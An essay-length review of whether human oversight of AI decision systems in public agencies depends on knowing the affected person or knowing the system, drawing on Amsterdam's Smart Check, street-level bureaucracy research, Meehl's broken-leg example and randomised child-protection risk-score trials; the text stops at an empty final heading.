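# Whether human oversight of AI depends on knowing the affected person or knowing the system

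## Background: AI decisions, the people who check them, and frontline discretion

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the practice of having people monitor an AI system and step in when its output looks wrong or harmful. Public agencies use AI to help decide who receives a welfare benefit, which families a child-protection team investigates and whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. The usual response to concerns about machine error is that a person checks the result. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) gathered 41 policy documents that call for human oversight, including statutes, bills, official guidance and vendors' manuals, and these documents rarely cite evidence that it works.

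Whether human oversight of AI works depends partly on what the overseer knows. Researchers who study teachers, police officers and welfare caseworkers have long stressed the importance of knowing the individual the worker is dealing with. Many rules and design proposals for AI instead call for the overseer to understand the system. An overseer is anyone who can check an AI's output and change, stop or escalate it. The affected person is the subject of the AI's decision or someone who bears its consequences.

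### One claim, from database to decision letter

Amsterdam tried a system called Smart Check on live welfare applications for a few months in 2023 and then dropped it, leaving an unusually full record. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of the algorithms its agencies use, describes how an application moves through Smart Check.

Suppose a resident applies for benefit during the trial, and her application enters the software of the city's income department. Smart Check takes her address and housing situation from the residents' register, and her income, assets and any earlier benefits from the department's own files. It computes a risk score from 15 such data points. The cut-off was 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by an investigative newsroom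 that obtained the code. An application that scores above the cut-off is labelled "worth investigating".

An employee of the enforcement department reads the application and decides whether it merits investigation. If not, it goes back for ordinary processing. If it does, a second enforcement employee investigates, and may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit her home. That employee then writes an opinion. A third employee, in income support, decides whether to grant, reject or dismiss the claim, and a colleague reviews the decision. The applicant receives the decision by letter and can object to it. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) notes that Dutch law obliges agencies to have a procedure for objections. An application without the label skips enforcement, but the income-support employee who handles it can still send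 it there if something looks odd.

The city's data scientists could intervene without opening an applicant's file. They chose the data points, trained the model on past investigations and set the cut-off. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had ordinarily flagged only about 7 percent of the beneficiary population. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was therefore too low. That would fit the outcome of the trial, in which investigations increased but the chance that an investigation found something barely changed. An enforcement employee could have spared one applicant a needless home visit, but could hardly have discovered from that one file whether the cut-off was wrong for everyone.

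Decisions at each step can affect people even when no one is rejected. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that investigations can delay payments people badly need, and that the city found no wrongdoing in more than half of its investigations of applications.

### Advising, reviewing, supervising

Smart Check advised the people who made the decisions. Risk scores in American bail hearings work the same way, in that the judge sees the score and may disregard it. In both cases the overseer is also the decision-maker, and nothing happens to the affected person until the overseer acts.

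With Dutch speeding fines, by contrast, a machine decides and a human reviews. Bovens and Zouridis explain that since 1990, cameras have photographed number plates, and a central collection agency's computers have turned the data into fines and sent them out without human help. An official first looks at a case only if the driver appeals. The reviewer therefore sees a small, self-selected set of cases in which somebody had the knowledge and energy to complain, and by then the harm may already have happened.

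A person can also supervise a system as a whole. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, from systemic oversight, such as a designer who watches for a decline in the model's accuracy across many patients and has it retrained. It adds a compliance layer, in which officers enforce regulations and contracts. Green, by contrast, reserves the term "human oversight" for judgement at the moment of a particular decision. Some of the disagreement about what overseers need to know probably comes from this difference in scope. A radiologist would struggle to check a report without knowing anything about the patient, but a designer who tracks error rates may not need to know who the patients are.

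### Why policy is made at the counter

The case for knowing the affected person draws heavily on the work of the American political scientist Michael Lipsky. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980, expanded 2010), he studied public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion, meaning they can choose among permitted decisions in a particular case. He called them street-level bureaucrats, though "frontline workers" is plainer. They include teachers, police officers, social workers and judges.

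Lipsky's central claim is that frontline workers make policy as well as carry it out. He wrote that policy is in important ways "made in the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers". Legislatures set benefit levels and eligibility categories, but workers still decide whether an applicant's trouble counts as an emergency, or whether a driver gets a warning or a ticket. Citizens mostly meet the state in such encounters, and the workers' combined decisions are what the agency does.

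Two of his examples show how much officials can do with their discretion. New York passed drug laws with mandatory life sentences, aimed at big dealers, but methadone patients who had sold an occasional dose also ended up in court. The district attorney, Richard Kuh, charged them with lesser crimes whose penalties he thought fitting. In Boston, the housing authority tried to integrate its projects by race with a rule that applicants would get offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Staff who wanted to protect their traditional clientele of elderly white tenants coached favoured applicants on how to qualify as emergencies, and acted on their files while other files stayed lost, and the integration plan failed. Discretion allowed mercy in New York and favouritism in Boston, and in both places officials were responding to what they knew, or thought they knew, about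 the people they dealt with.

Lipsky gives three reasons for not removing this discretion. First, frontline situations are often too complicated to reduce to a program; no police officer could carry instructions for every hostile encounter. Second, workers have to respond to the human side of a case, since the public wants agencies to be compassionate and flexible as well as impartial. Third, discretion sustains workers' self-respect and encourages clients to believe that workers can help them, which gives the welfare state some of its legitimacy. Writing more rules does not eliminate discretion. Welfare regulations were so long, and changed so often, that staff could only apply them selectively.

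One of these reasons depends on what programs can handle, which has changed a great deal since 1980. Better software does not settle whether people want a human being to weigh their circumstances, because that is a question about values.

Much of Lipsky's book, though, explains why workers don't know their clients well. A legal-aid lawyer might be responsible for 80 to 100 clients and be actively working for a dozen. An observer of one criminal court found that it handled 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less. Under such pressure, workers limit the demand on them, lower their aims and revise their view of clients, so that the gap between the job and the ideal becomes bearable. They sort people into types and develop shortcuts. They come to treat clients as "bundles of bureaucratically relevant attributes", a phrase that also fits Smart Check's 15 data points. Because the shortcuts decide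 who gets what, they become the policy. Lipsky opposed handing decisions about people to machines, but he did not excuse the agencies as they stood, where having a human make the decision did not ensure that the decision-maker knew the claimant.

### From the counter to the software

Two decades later Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, both Dutch scholars of public administration, argued that in some agencies face-to-face contact between officials and the public was disappearing. Their best example is the Dutch system of student grants. At first, most officials knew their students. They sometimes telephoned to ask how a student was doing, or asked the dean about his progress. They also decided that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department once refused support after seeing a student arrive by car.

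Computers came in during the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, which left less room for judgement. By the early 1980s officials could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed, and Bovens and Zouridis write that in practice "they merely pressed a button". A 1986 statute then specified the assessment in detail, and form processors replaced the allocating officers. A person assessed an application only if the student objected. By the turn of the century applicants were entering most of their data themselves, and the remaining staff worked mainly on the systems.

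Bovens and Zouridis call these stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. They argue that in system-level bureaucracy, judgement moves to the people who turn statutes into code, who must decide what vague terms mean and which databases to link. The designers of the student-grant software, for example, had to interpret the rules on travel expenses to translate them into an algorithm, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation. Bovens and Zouridis limit the argument to large agencies that process thousands of routine legal decisions, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

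Later research gives more support to the idea that discretion moves than to the idea that it leaves the front line altogether. Luo (2024) systematically reviewed the literature in a master's thesis, *Street-Level Bureaucratic Responses to Government Technology*, and found that digital tools obscure and alter frontline judgement without eliminating it, and that new forms of discretion appear around the tools. The review found limited evidence for a complete shift to system-level bureaucracy.

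Dedyaev (2026) points out in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* that an official could soften a rule for one claimant, but once the rule is in code, softening it means redesigning the system. His starkest example is MiDAS, Michigan's program for detecting unemployment fraud, which falsely accused tens of thousands of people. A single administrative decision put it into use, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. Letting caseworkers overrule the software is, in effect, an attempt to restore their discretion. Dedyaev doubts that it does, since the reviewer may lend legitimacy to the output without correcting it.

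Before Dutch student grants were automated, the grants officer knew the student and knew how decisions were made, because he made them. Afterwards, the designers knew how decisions were made, but for most applications nobody knew the student.

### Terms, and three claims to test

Case knowledge is what an overseer knows, from any source, about the affected person and her situation. For example, a caseworker might know that a deposit that looks like undeclared income was a loan from the claimant's sister. System knowledge is what an overseer knows about an AI's inputs, purpose, reliability and failure modes. A failure mode is a recurring kind of error together with the conditions that cause it. An analyst might know, for instance, that Smart Check was trained on files in which suspicion was far more common than in ordinary applications, and so expect it to flag too many people.

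An override is a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation, as when the enforcement employee sends a flagged application back for ordinary processing. A wrong override is one that rejects a correct recommendation. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of the quality of oversight, and some overrides have causes unrelated to AI error. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, 2026) found that, in data on scarce housing, override rates rose when recent departures had freed places and fell when services were congested.

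Automation bias means following an automated recommendation despite available signs that it is wrong. For example, a clerk might refuse a claim because the screen lists a salary, even though the file contains a dismissal letter. The problem is older than current AI. Bovens and Zouridis cite a study from 2000 of Dutch civil servants using expert systems, which are programs that apply coded legal rules. Most errors arose where the program covered only part of the decision and staff relied on it too heavily. Amsterdam knew of the danger and, according to the Algorithm Register, planned work instructions and staff training to counter it.

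Oversight is effective if it results in fewer or less severe harms than the same AI would have caused without the overseer. This follows Gaube and colleagues, who judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The standard counts the overseer's own mistakes, so someone who corrects ten bad recommendations but overturns fifteen good ones of equal weight has made matters worse, however well she knew the claimants. Doing better than the human process that the AI replaced is a separate standard. For example, the Pulitzer Center reports that before Smart Check, Amsterdam's caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the first version of the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality. That comparison can help a city decide whether to buy the software, but it doesn't measure what overseers contribute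 once the software is running.

With these terms in place, the view that oversight depends on knowing the affected person divides into three claims, which need different evidence.

- Case knowledge is necessary: no overseer can be effective without it. A single well-documented overseer who reduced harm while knowing nothing about the individuals concerned would refute this as a general claim, though it might still hold for people who review cases one at a time.
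- Case knowledge is sufficient: an overseer who has it will be effective, whatever she knows about the system. Overseers who know the person well and still accept bad recommendations, or overturn good ones, count against this.
- Case knowledge is worth more than system knowledge: an agency with a fixed amount of staff time prevents more harm by spending it on the case than on the machine. Showing that caseworkers caught errors because they knew the claimant does not establish this. It takes a comparison with what the same effort spent on understanding the system would have caught, and the answer could differ between a caseworker, an appeal officer and a designer.

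## What knowing the affected person means, and why oversight is said to need it

"Case knowledge" covers several kinds of knowledge, and an overseer can have one without the others. An overseer might know everything in a claimant's file without having spoken to the claimant, or might have known the claimant for years without reading the file. The argument that oversight needs case knowledge is much stronger for some kinds than for others.

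### Four things called knowing the person

Suppose a child-protection agency uses a model to score reported families for risk, and its records show that a boy in one family has missed four medical appointments. The person who has to check the score might know only what is in the file. She might also have off-record information, which is anything relevant that the model does not receive as input. For example, a neighbour may have told her that the boy sleeps at his aunt's flat when his mother works nights.

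She might understand what a fact means in this family's life. The clinic has moved across the city and the mother finishes her shift at eight in the morning, so the missed appointments probably have more to do with the bus journey than with neglect. Or she might be acquainted with the family, having dealt with them directly over time, and could notice that a boy who always ran to the door now stays in his room. Of the four, only acquaintance should be called "intimate".

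What counts as off-record information depends on what the software uses. If the model uses only the number of missed appointments, a doctor's letter counts as off-record even though it is in the file, until the agency starts feeding letters to the model. Understanding what a fact means is also hard to separate from having further facts, since the bus route and the night shift are facts too. But an overseer could have all of these facts and fail to connect them, so understanding is worth treating separately.

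Here is how three people who might check the score would compare.

| Overseer | Facts in the file | Off-record information | What the facts mean | Acquaintance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline worker who took the call | If she has time to look | What the caller said, and how | Some, from her questions | None with the family |
| Caseworker who has visited for five years | Often only part | A great deal, some of it stale | Best placed to judge | Yes |
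| Stranger with the complete file | All | Any page the model doesn't use | By inference | None |

The hotline worker has never met the family, yet she has information that the model lacks, such as the caller's hesitation or the answer to a question she thought to ask. But her direct knowledge is of the caller, who may be mistaken or malicious. Zacka (2017), in *When the State Meets the Street*, allows that emergency call operators might count as frontline workers, because talking to people in distress makes emotional demands like those of meeting them. This comparison concerns emotional strain, so it doesn't make a phone call equivalent to five years of visits.

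A caseworker with five years' experience may have visited this family throughout that time or met them only on Monday. Even if she has just met them, she has professional expertise, which Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* as the tacit and explicit knowledge that workers develop in a field. That expertise helps her guess what missed appointments usually mean, but it is knowledge of families in general. A caseworker who does know this family may be relying on out-of-date information.

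Most case files that a stranger would rely on are incomplete. Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021), in *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, held a workshop with about 35 Danish caseworkers and interviewed five who specialise in finding work for unemployed people. They describe caseworkers assembling a case before each meeting from colleagues' memos, union documents and specialists' medical descriptions. They also cite earlier research on Danish job centres, which found the information spread across more than 20 IT systems and organisations. A stranger who reads such a file learns only the part of its contributors' knowledge of the person that they wrote down.

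### What frontline workers know, and how they learn it

Maynard-Moody and Musheno collected frontline workers' own stories for *Cops, Teachers, Counselors* (2003, expanded 2022) to find out how the workers think about the people they deal with. The project's archived data, *Justice in the Delivery of Government Services*, cover 48 police officers, middle-school teachers and vocational rehabilitation counsellors at five sites in two American states between 1996 and 1999. Each worker outlined two or three stories about times when a sense of fairness or unfairness had affected a decision. A researcher then taped the worker telling them, interrupting as little as possible and saving questions for the end.

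The project produced more than 100 stories. Lotta and Pires (2023), reviewing the new edition in *Cops, teachers, and counselors, stories from the front lines of public service*, say earlier research had concentrated on how workers adapt formal rules to cope with bad conditions. Maynard-Moody and Musheno call this the state-agent narrative, in which the worker relates mainly to the rules and uses discretion partly to protect herself. They added a citizen-agent narrative, in which she relates mainly to the person. She judges his identity, character and conduct face to face, then adjusts the rules to fit her judgement.

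The stories are good evidence that workers' beliefs about a person affect what the workers do, but much weaker evidence that those beliefs are true. The workers chose which stories to tell, and the method did not include asking the citizens concerned. Much of what the workers thought they knew was also a judgment of someone's character. If a caseworker overrides a risk score because the father seems to her a decent man, she may have noticed something the model missed, or she may just like him.

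The 2022 edition adds a third account, the knowledge-agent narrative, which focuses on what workers learn from their profession and in the field. The caseworker who met the family on Monday has similar expertise. The account suggests that some of the skill people attribute to knowing the individual is skill with a kind of case, which an experienced worker could apply to a file without having met the person.

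Zacka, a political theorist, spent eight months as a receptionist at an antipoverty agency in a large city in the north-eastern United States. He started in the busiest season for winter fuel assistance, on the morning the office stopped taking people without appointments. A man with two screaming children shouted at him. Zacka felt sympathy, then an urge to restore his authority, and then told the man he was just doing his job. That afternoon, a case manager whose client hadn't turned up told Zacka to see her if someone without an appointment seemed to need a meeting. Within a day he had the power to choose people from the waiting room to be seen, though he could hardly have known more about them than they showed or told him there.

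So someone can meet a person face to face without being acquainted with them. Zacka makes a related distinction between social workers, who see the same people repeatedly, and police officers, who often meet people only once. In his account, frontline workers all hear people's personal stories and have to turn them into administrative "cases", often by redescribing them creatively and forcing them to fit. If that's right, even a carefully kept file rewords the person's story and leaves out what didn't fit the form.

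The worker who checks a model's output may also have supplied its inputs. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, spent two years studying an agency where caseworkers had to collect information about families and feed it to algorithms. A caseworker who misread a family when she filled in the form will probably misread it the same way when she reviews the score. Someone who knows the family less well but has not already formed a view of it might then be the better check.

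Zacka also doubts that contact alone produces knowledge. He argues that the pressure of the job pushes workers, even dedicated and competent ones, towards one of three narrow dispositions: indifference, enforcement or caregiving. Each disposition filters what a worker notices. After an hour with the same claimant, an enforcer might know about an undeclared deposit and a caregiver about a sick child.

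### The argument, and what a model leaves out

The argument that oversight needs case knowledge has four steps:

1. Every rule or model leaves out something that matters in some cases.
2. An overseer can learn what is missing only by attending to the individual.
3. An overseer who lacks the missing fact cannot tell a right output from a wrong one.
4. So oversight needs knowledge of the individual.

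The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic illustration in the 1950s. A sociologist has an equation that uses a professor's age, academic field and introversion to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight, and it gives a probability of 0.9. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible sociologist would then disregard the equation's prediction. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are rare, and none appeared in the cases used to build it.

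Meehl had reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, and found that the statistical ones usually did as well or better. He did not mean the broken-leg example as a general licence to overrule formulas, and he expected people who went looking for broken legs to find too many. The example shows that a good model can be wrong when it lacks a relevant fact, but not how often this happens.

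*Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) gives a more general reason to expect gaps. A "street-level algorithm" is software that makes decisions about people directly, by analogy with Lipsky's frontline workers. A human official who faces an unfamiliar case can consider what the rule is for and adjust where it applies before deciding. The software applies the boundary it has already learned, and at best someone corrects it afterwards.

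Their example is Facebook's ban on nudity. After mothers protested in 2008 about the removal of breastfeeding photographs, the company made an exception for breastfeeding. Its moderators then had to decide whether a photograph counted if the baby wasn't eating, if the child was much older, or if it wasn't a child at all. They argued about what each answer would imply before setting the boundary, whereas a classifier trained to detect nudity would have sorted the photographs without that debate.

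Alkhatib and Bernstein make the same point about courts. If legislators could foresee every relevant circumstance, they could write a table that assigned a sentence to each combination of crime and evidence, and nobody would need a trial. They think societies insist on trials largely because some relevant features of a case are hard to encode or unexpected.

An agency can respond to a broken leg by adding a field for injuries. A successor to Amsterdam's Smart Check could use ten times as many data points, or read the letters and case notes directly. Each addition gives the system some information that used to be off the record, which raises the question of whether anything important would still be missing.

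Alkhatib and Bernstein reply that more data helps least where cases are most unusual. Some people have a rare combination of traits. If six independent traits are each found in one person in ten, only one person in a million has all six. An agency with 10,000 past cases would almost certainly have no match for such a person, and one with a million could expect only one. The world also changes after training. YouTube's software withheld advertising income from videos with words like "transgender" in the title, treating them as sexual content. Alkhatib and Bernstein suggest that public discussion of gender had moved on while the training data had not.

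The argument from rare combinations is weaker than it seems. A model doesn't need to have seen a combination of traits before if the traits affect the outcome in much the same way together as they do separately. The missing data matters when they don't, and how often that happens will vary by the kind of decision. The human overseer has probably never seen the combination either. Meehl's sociologist needs no experience of professors with broken legs, because he knows how broken legs affect people in general.

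Part of the case against software is also out of date. Alkhatib and Bernstein wrote that the most advanced AI systems of their day could not reflect on the purpose of their tasks. Current language models can consider whether a rule was meant for an odd case before they answer, so the claim that software reconsiders its criteria only after the decision is now true of only some systems. But reasoning about purpose does not supply missing facts, and a system will still send the professor to the cinema if nobody has told it about the leg.

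The first step therefore holds up in its modest form, which is that most models that make decisions about people will lack something relevant to some of them. But that would be true whether a model had a gap in one case out of five or one in 50,000, and only the first gives an agency much reason to pay someone to check.

### How an overseer could find out

The sociologist in Meehl's example never meets the professor. A doctor tells him about the broken leg in a single sentence. The sociologist doesn't need to know the professor's habits or temperament, or what the cinema means to him. The most famous example of case knowledge therefore involves information from outside the record but no acquaintance with the person.

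Many real gaps are like this. A claimant can explain an odd deposit in one line, and a doctor's letter can explain a missed appointment. An agency could collect a lot of this information by asking everyone, before it acts on a decision, whether anything has changed since their last form. Alkhatib and Bernstein's more elaborate proposal is to show people the cases that the software treated as most similar to their own. A video-maker whose work was grouped with sexual videos could then say how hers differs, and a judge could see that the software had compared a defendant with the wrong people. In neither case would the affected person and the reviewer need a relationship with each other.

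Someone who thinks oversight depends on knowing the affected person can point out that the doctor had examined the professor, and that the sociologist benefited from what the doctor knew. Asking also works only if the overseer thinks of the right question and the person is willing to answer it. People may not tell a stranger with a form about an addiction or a violent partner. Alkhatib and Bernstein cite evidence that women are less likely than men to ask for exceptions, so an agency that waits for people to volunteer their circumstances could favour men.

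Listening also takes time. Zacka, discussing his book for Rorotoko, asked whether an official should listen attentively when a client opens up about a sensitive problem, or cut the story short because the waiting room is full. The client may reach the relevant fact only at the end of a long story, and neither of them knows in advance whether the story contains it.

The case for knowing the affected person is strongest when the important fact is a change from what is normal for them, or when they can't or won't speak for themselves. Only someone who has seen a child on ordinary days knows that his quietness in a clinic is new. The same goes for an old man with dementia who has lost his appetite, or a pupil whose handwriting has got much worse. A careful stranger might notice the change from dated notes by several visitors, but only if each visitor had recorded the ordinary days too.

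Acquaintance therefore matters more in child protection, teaching and long-term care than in most benefit claims, where the missing fact is often something a competent adult could tell the agency. The second step of the argument is plausible if "attending to the individual" includes reading a letter or making a phone call, but then it doesn't support the case for acquaintance. If the phrase means getting to know someone, the step is false for the professor and for many claimants.

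The meaning of facts falls somewhere in between. An overseer who learns that the mother works nights still has to see that this explains the appointments. General knowledge of shift work and buses is often enough for that. When the family's life is very different from her own, she needs an explanation from the family or from a colleague who knows the neighbourhood. Flügge and colleagues cite a study of a family department in which caseworkers who "got stuck" on a hard case asked colleagues for their view. This suggests that a team can understand a person together, even if no one member understands everything.

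### Errors that show in the output

Some errors are visible in the output itself. A letter might refuse a grant because the applicant is over 65 but give a date of birth that makes her 40. A payment schedule might not add up. Alkhatib and Bernstein describe fraudulent cartoons that YouTube's software failed to flag, including one of Peppa Pig being tortured at a dentist's. Some videos of this kind reached YouTube's service for children. Anyone who watched the Peppa Pig video could have seen that it should be flagged, without knowing who had uploaded it or which child was watching.

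In their account of online piecework, requesters on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk often rely on software to decide whether a worker has done a task properly. The software compares her answer with other workers' answers or with a stored correct one, and it can deny her pay for a good but unusual answer. A person who read the answer could often see that it was good. That person would need to understand the task but not to know the worker.

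The YouTube creators found their error in another way, by experimenting on the software. When they removed the word "transgender" from a title and left the rest of the video unchanged, the advertising came back. They drew on what they knew about their own videos, but the pattern in the system's responses exposed the fault, and a tester with no connection to them could have run the same experiment. Likewise, nobody needed to know an applicant to suspect Smart Check's cut-off.

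The best reply is to concede all of these cases and point to those that remain, where the calculation is sound but the facts are incomplete. The equation's 0.9 for the professor may have been exactly right given his age, field and introversion, but studying the number would not have revealed his broken leg. Likewise, a risk score may correctly weigh four missed appointments without access to the reason for them. In such cases the output looks just like a correct one, so the overseer needs the missing fact or at least a hint that something is missing.

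The hint may come from knowing the system. An overseer who knows that the score counts missed appointments but not the reasons for them has grounds to call families who have missed many, before she knows anything about them.

People who cite Meehl's example for the value of case knowledge can easily miss that it also depends on knowledge of the system. The sociologist knows what is in his equation. If it had already included a measure of the professor's mobility that day, lowering the prediction again because of the broken leg would have counted the same fact twice. A caseworker faces this problem whenever she adjusts a score. She may mark the risk down because she knows that an aunt lives upstairs and helps with the boy. If the model already takes account of relatives nearby, her adjustment makes a good estimate worse, even though her knowledge of the family is accurate. An overseer therefore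 needs to know whether the model already uses a piece of information before adjusting a score for it.

The argument supports a narrower conclusion than that oversight needs knowledge of the individual. Someone who checks outputs one at a time needs information from outside the record to correct errors caused by a missing fact, and sometimes she needs to understand the person's life to see why the fact matters. The argument gives no reason to think that an analyst who watches error rates needs either. It requires acquaintance with the person only when no file or question would reveal the fact in time. Only studies of actual overrides can settle whether overseers who have the information improve on the software when they use it.

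### Attention owed for its own sake

Some defenders of human judgement would say that counting errors is the wrong test. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, observes that arguments for tempering algorithms with human judgement often appeal implicitly to individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice in this sense. A statistical model would fail this standard however rich its inputs, because it works by generalising from earlier cases.

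Taken literally, the standard rules out most human decisions too. The sociologist generalises about broken legs, the veteran caseworker about missed appointments, and Lipsky's overloaded officials about almost everyone they meet. A weaker version requires only that the decision-maker be "open to the possibility that each client presents special circumstances", which is what Lipsky wanted of frontline workers in a passage that Alkhatib and Bernstein quote. A person can generalise and still meet that requirement. But this version weakens the contrast with machines, because engineers can try to build that openness into a system.

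Geddes (2022) argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that law has traditionally earned its credibility by evaluating the individual carefully, whereas a predictive algorithm gets its authority from facts about a population. She considers the use of such algorithms in judicial decisions incompatible with law's commitment to individualised justice. A defendant might accept that 70 percent of people like him miss their court date and still object that nobody has evaluated him as an individual, and his objection would stand even if the prediction turned out to be right.

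Zacka derives a similar duty from democratic theory. He holds that public agencies owe citizens efficiency, fairness, responsiveness and respect, and that responsiveness means paying attention to each person's particular needs and circumstances. He follows the French political theorist Pierre Rosanvallon, who argues that citizens of democracies no longer accept one-size-fits-all treatment and expect officials to listen. Zacka also holds that an encounter with an official assigns a person standing, so how the state treats people matters as much as what it gives them. Green reports public feeling along these lines, citing research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them and mentioning protesters whose signs read "Families over Algorithms".

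A duty of attention may not amount to a right to have a human decide. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, notes that European law has embraced such a right and that American law is moving the same way, although no jurisdiction has defined it precisely. Green cites Huq for the view that a general right may be inadvisable, and Binns for the claim that decisions involving ethical and contextual analysis still require human judgement. These positions are compatible, because a state could owe people a human hearing on whether to remove a child without owing them one for every parking fine.

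If there is a duty of individual attention that holds even where attention doesn't make decisions more accurate, it concerns how an agency treats people rather than how it catches errors. An official can succeed at one and fail at the other. Suppose an official listens to a claimant for an hour, takes her seriously, and then signs a refusal that the software got wrong. He has given her the attention she was due but has failed as an overseer. An analyst who notices that refusals doubled after a software update, traces the fault and has 300 claims reopened is an excellent overseer, even though she has given no claimant individual attention.

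The duty to listen is also owed to the affected person, who can waive it. A claimant could reasonably prefer a quick automatic answer to a conversation, and the agency would not wrong her by skipping the conversation. But a family reported for abuse could not excuse the agency from checking the risk score for errors, because the check also protects the child. The listener need not be the overseer either. An agency could meet both obligations by having one employee hear people out and another test the software, provided that what the first employee hears can still affect the decision.

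Attention to individuals can conflict with accuracy and fairness. Supporters of bail algorithms hope to jail far fewer people without any rise in crime, and Alkhatib and Bernstein mention a figure of 40 percent. A defendant who would go free under the formula but stay in jail after a patient hearing has good reason to prefer the formula. In Zacka's waiting room, the man who shouted came close to getting more attention than those who waited quietly, and Zacka asked himself whether he should ignore the others' needs just because they were quiet. How much accuracy or equal treatment to give up for a hearing is a moral and political choice. Researchers can use error rates to measure the accuracy lost, but not to prove that nobody is owed a hearing.

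## Studies in which knowledge of the case corrected the AI

Workers who handle calls about child abuse have little time to decide which families to investigate, and several American counties now give them a risk score to help. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, report a randomised trial of such a score in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five workers met every weekday morning to go through new calls. Someone read out the hotline worker's account of each call, others looked up the family's history, and the team talked until everyone agreed whether to send an investigator. They sent one in about 30 percent of cases.

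### A randomised trial in child protection

For a random selection of families, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score came from a model that predicted whether the agency would take the child into foster care within two years. A score of 20 meant a 48 percent chance, and a score of 1 meant less than half a percent. The designers trained the model on about 500,000 past referrals, and most of its predictive power came from the household's earlier dealings with child protection. The model did not use the new allegation, so what the caller had just reported was off-record information.

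The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills measured harm using statewide hospital records, so their measure did not depend on the agency's own view of what counted as abuse. Children whose families had a score available later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the other children, about 13 per 100 children compared with 17. If the score made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 times in 100 (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose families had a score available (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them, though other methods gave similar results.

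When workers had the score, they chose different children to investigate, but they investigated no more families overall and no more of the high-scoring ones, so following the score does not explain this result. Investigators found an injury on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6 percent when it didn't. The children whom teams with the score decided not to investigate also had somewhat less harm in their later hospital records, so the teams had apparently become better at telling who was safe.

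### What the workers contributed

The teams' notes give some idea of how a score based on a family's past could help people judge a new allegation. With the score available, the notes were more likely to mention siblings or custody (63 percent of cases, against 59 percent without it) and to use words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" (69 percent, against 65 percent). Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on how the new allegation fitted into it. The shifts are small, and counting words is a crude way to measure attention. But the reduction in harm also came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes contained a question mark or a word like "unclear", and extra thought should help most in those cases.

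The teams used two kinds of case knowledge: information from the call that was not in the records, and an understanding, developed through discussion, of what the facts meant for the family. For instance, a report that a father is drinking means more if the last investigator found him sober. Teams sometimes also had details from an earlier investigation, but no team member needed to have met the family.

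The trial varied only access to the score, so the workers for both groups of families knew the case. It shows that people with case knowledge do better with an algorithm than without one. It could not directly test whether adding those people improves on the algorithm alone, which matters more for oversight, because the law prevented Grimon and Mills from making decisions by score alone. They instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had simply investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores.

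Grimon and Mills started from the families whose teams had no score. Where the team and the rule agreed about a child, they could use the actual outcome. Where the team had investigated a child whom the rule would have passed over, they assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm, which favours the rule. Where the rule would have investigated a child whom the team passed over, they tried a range of guesses about how much an investigation would have helped. Under realistic guesses, workers with the score did better than the rule, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Given how much the assumptions favour the rule, this is decent evidence that the workers were adding something, though it isn't proof.

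The rule was also easy to improve on because it ignored what the call alleged. No sensible agency would ignore a clear report of sexual abuse because the family had no history, and state law would not allow it to. The agency also could not lawfully investigate a high-scoring family over a call that alleged nothing amounting to abuse or neglect. A current language model could take the text of the call into account, which would leave workers less to add.

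The trial does not isolate case knowledge either, because the workers also knew much about the system. Before it began, the agency used examples to teach them not to decide by the score alone. They knew what went into the score, and at the end supervisors correctly recalled that it summarised history and did not cover every kind of future risk. A worker who knows that the score leaves out today's allegation has a good idea of how to combine the two, and Grimon and Mills think this clarity helped. Separating the effects of case knowledge and system knowledge would require a trial in which some teams got the score without learning what went into it.

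In Northampton County, however, decisions improved as they moved closer to an algorithm's risk score, so the algorithm may have corrected supervisors more than they corrected it. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised 4,752 child referrals in the county, where supervisors saw the score alongside the usual case records. With the score, more of the children at highest predicted risk went into foster care or received services, little changed for the rest, and the agency received fewer later reports of maltreatment.

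### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

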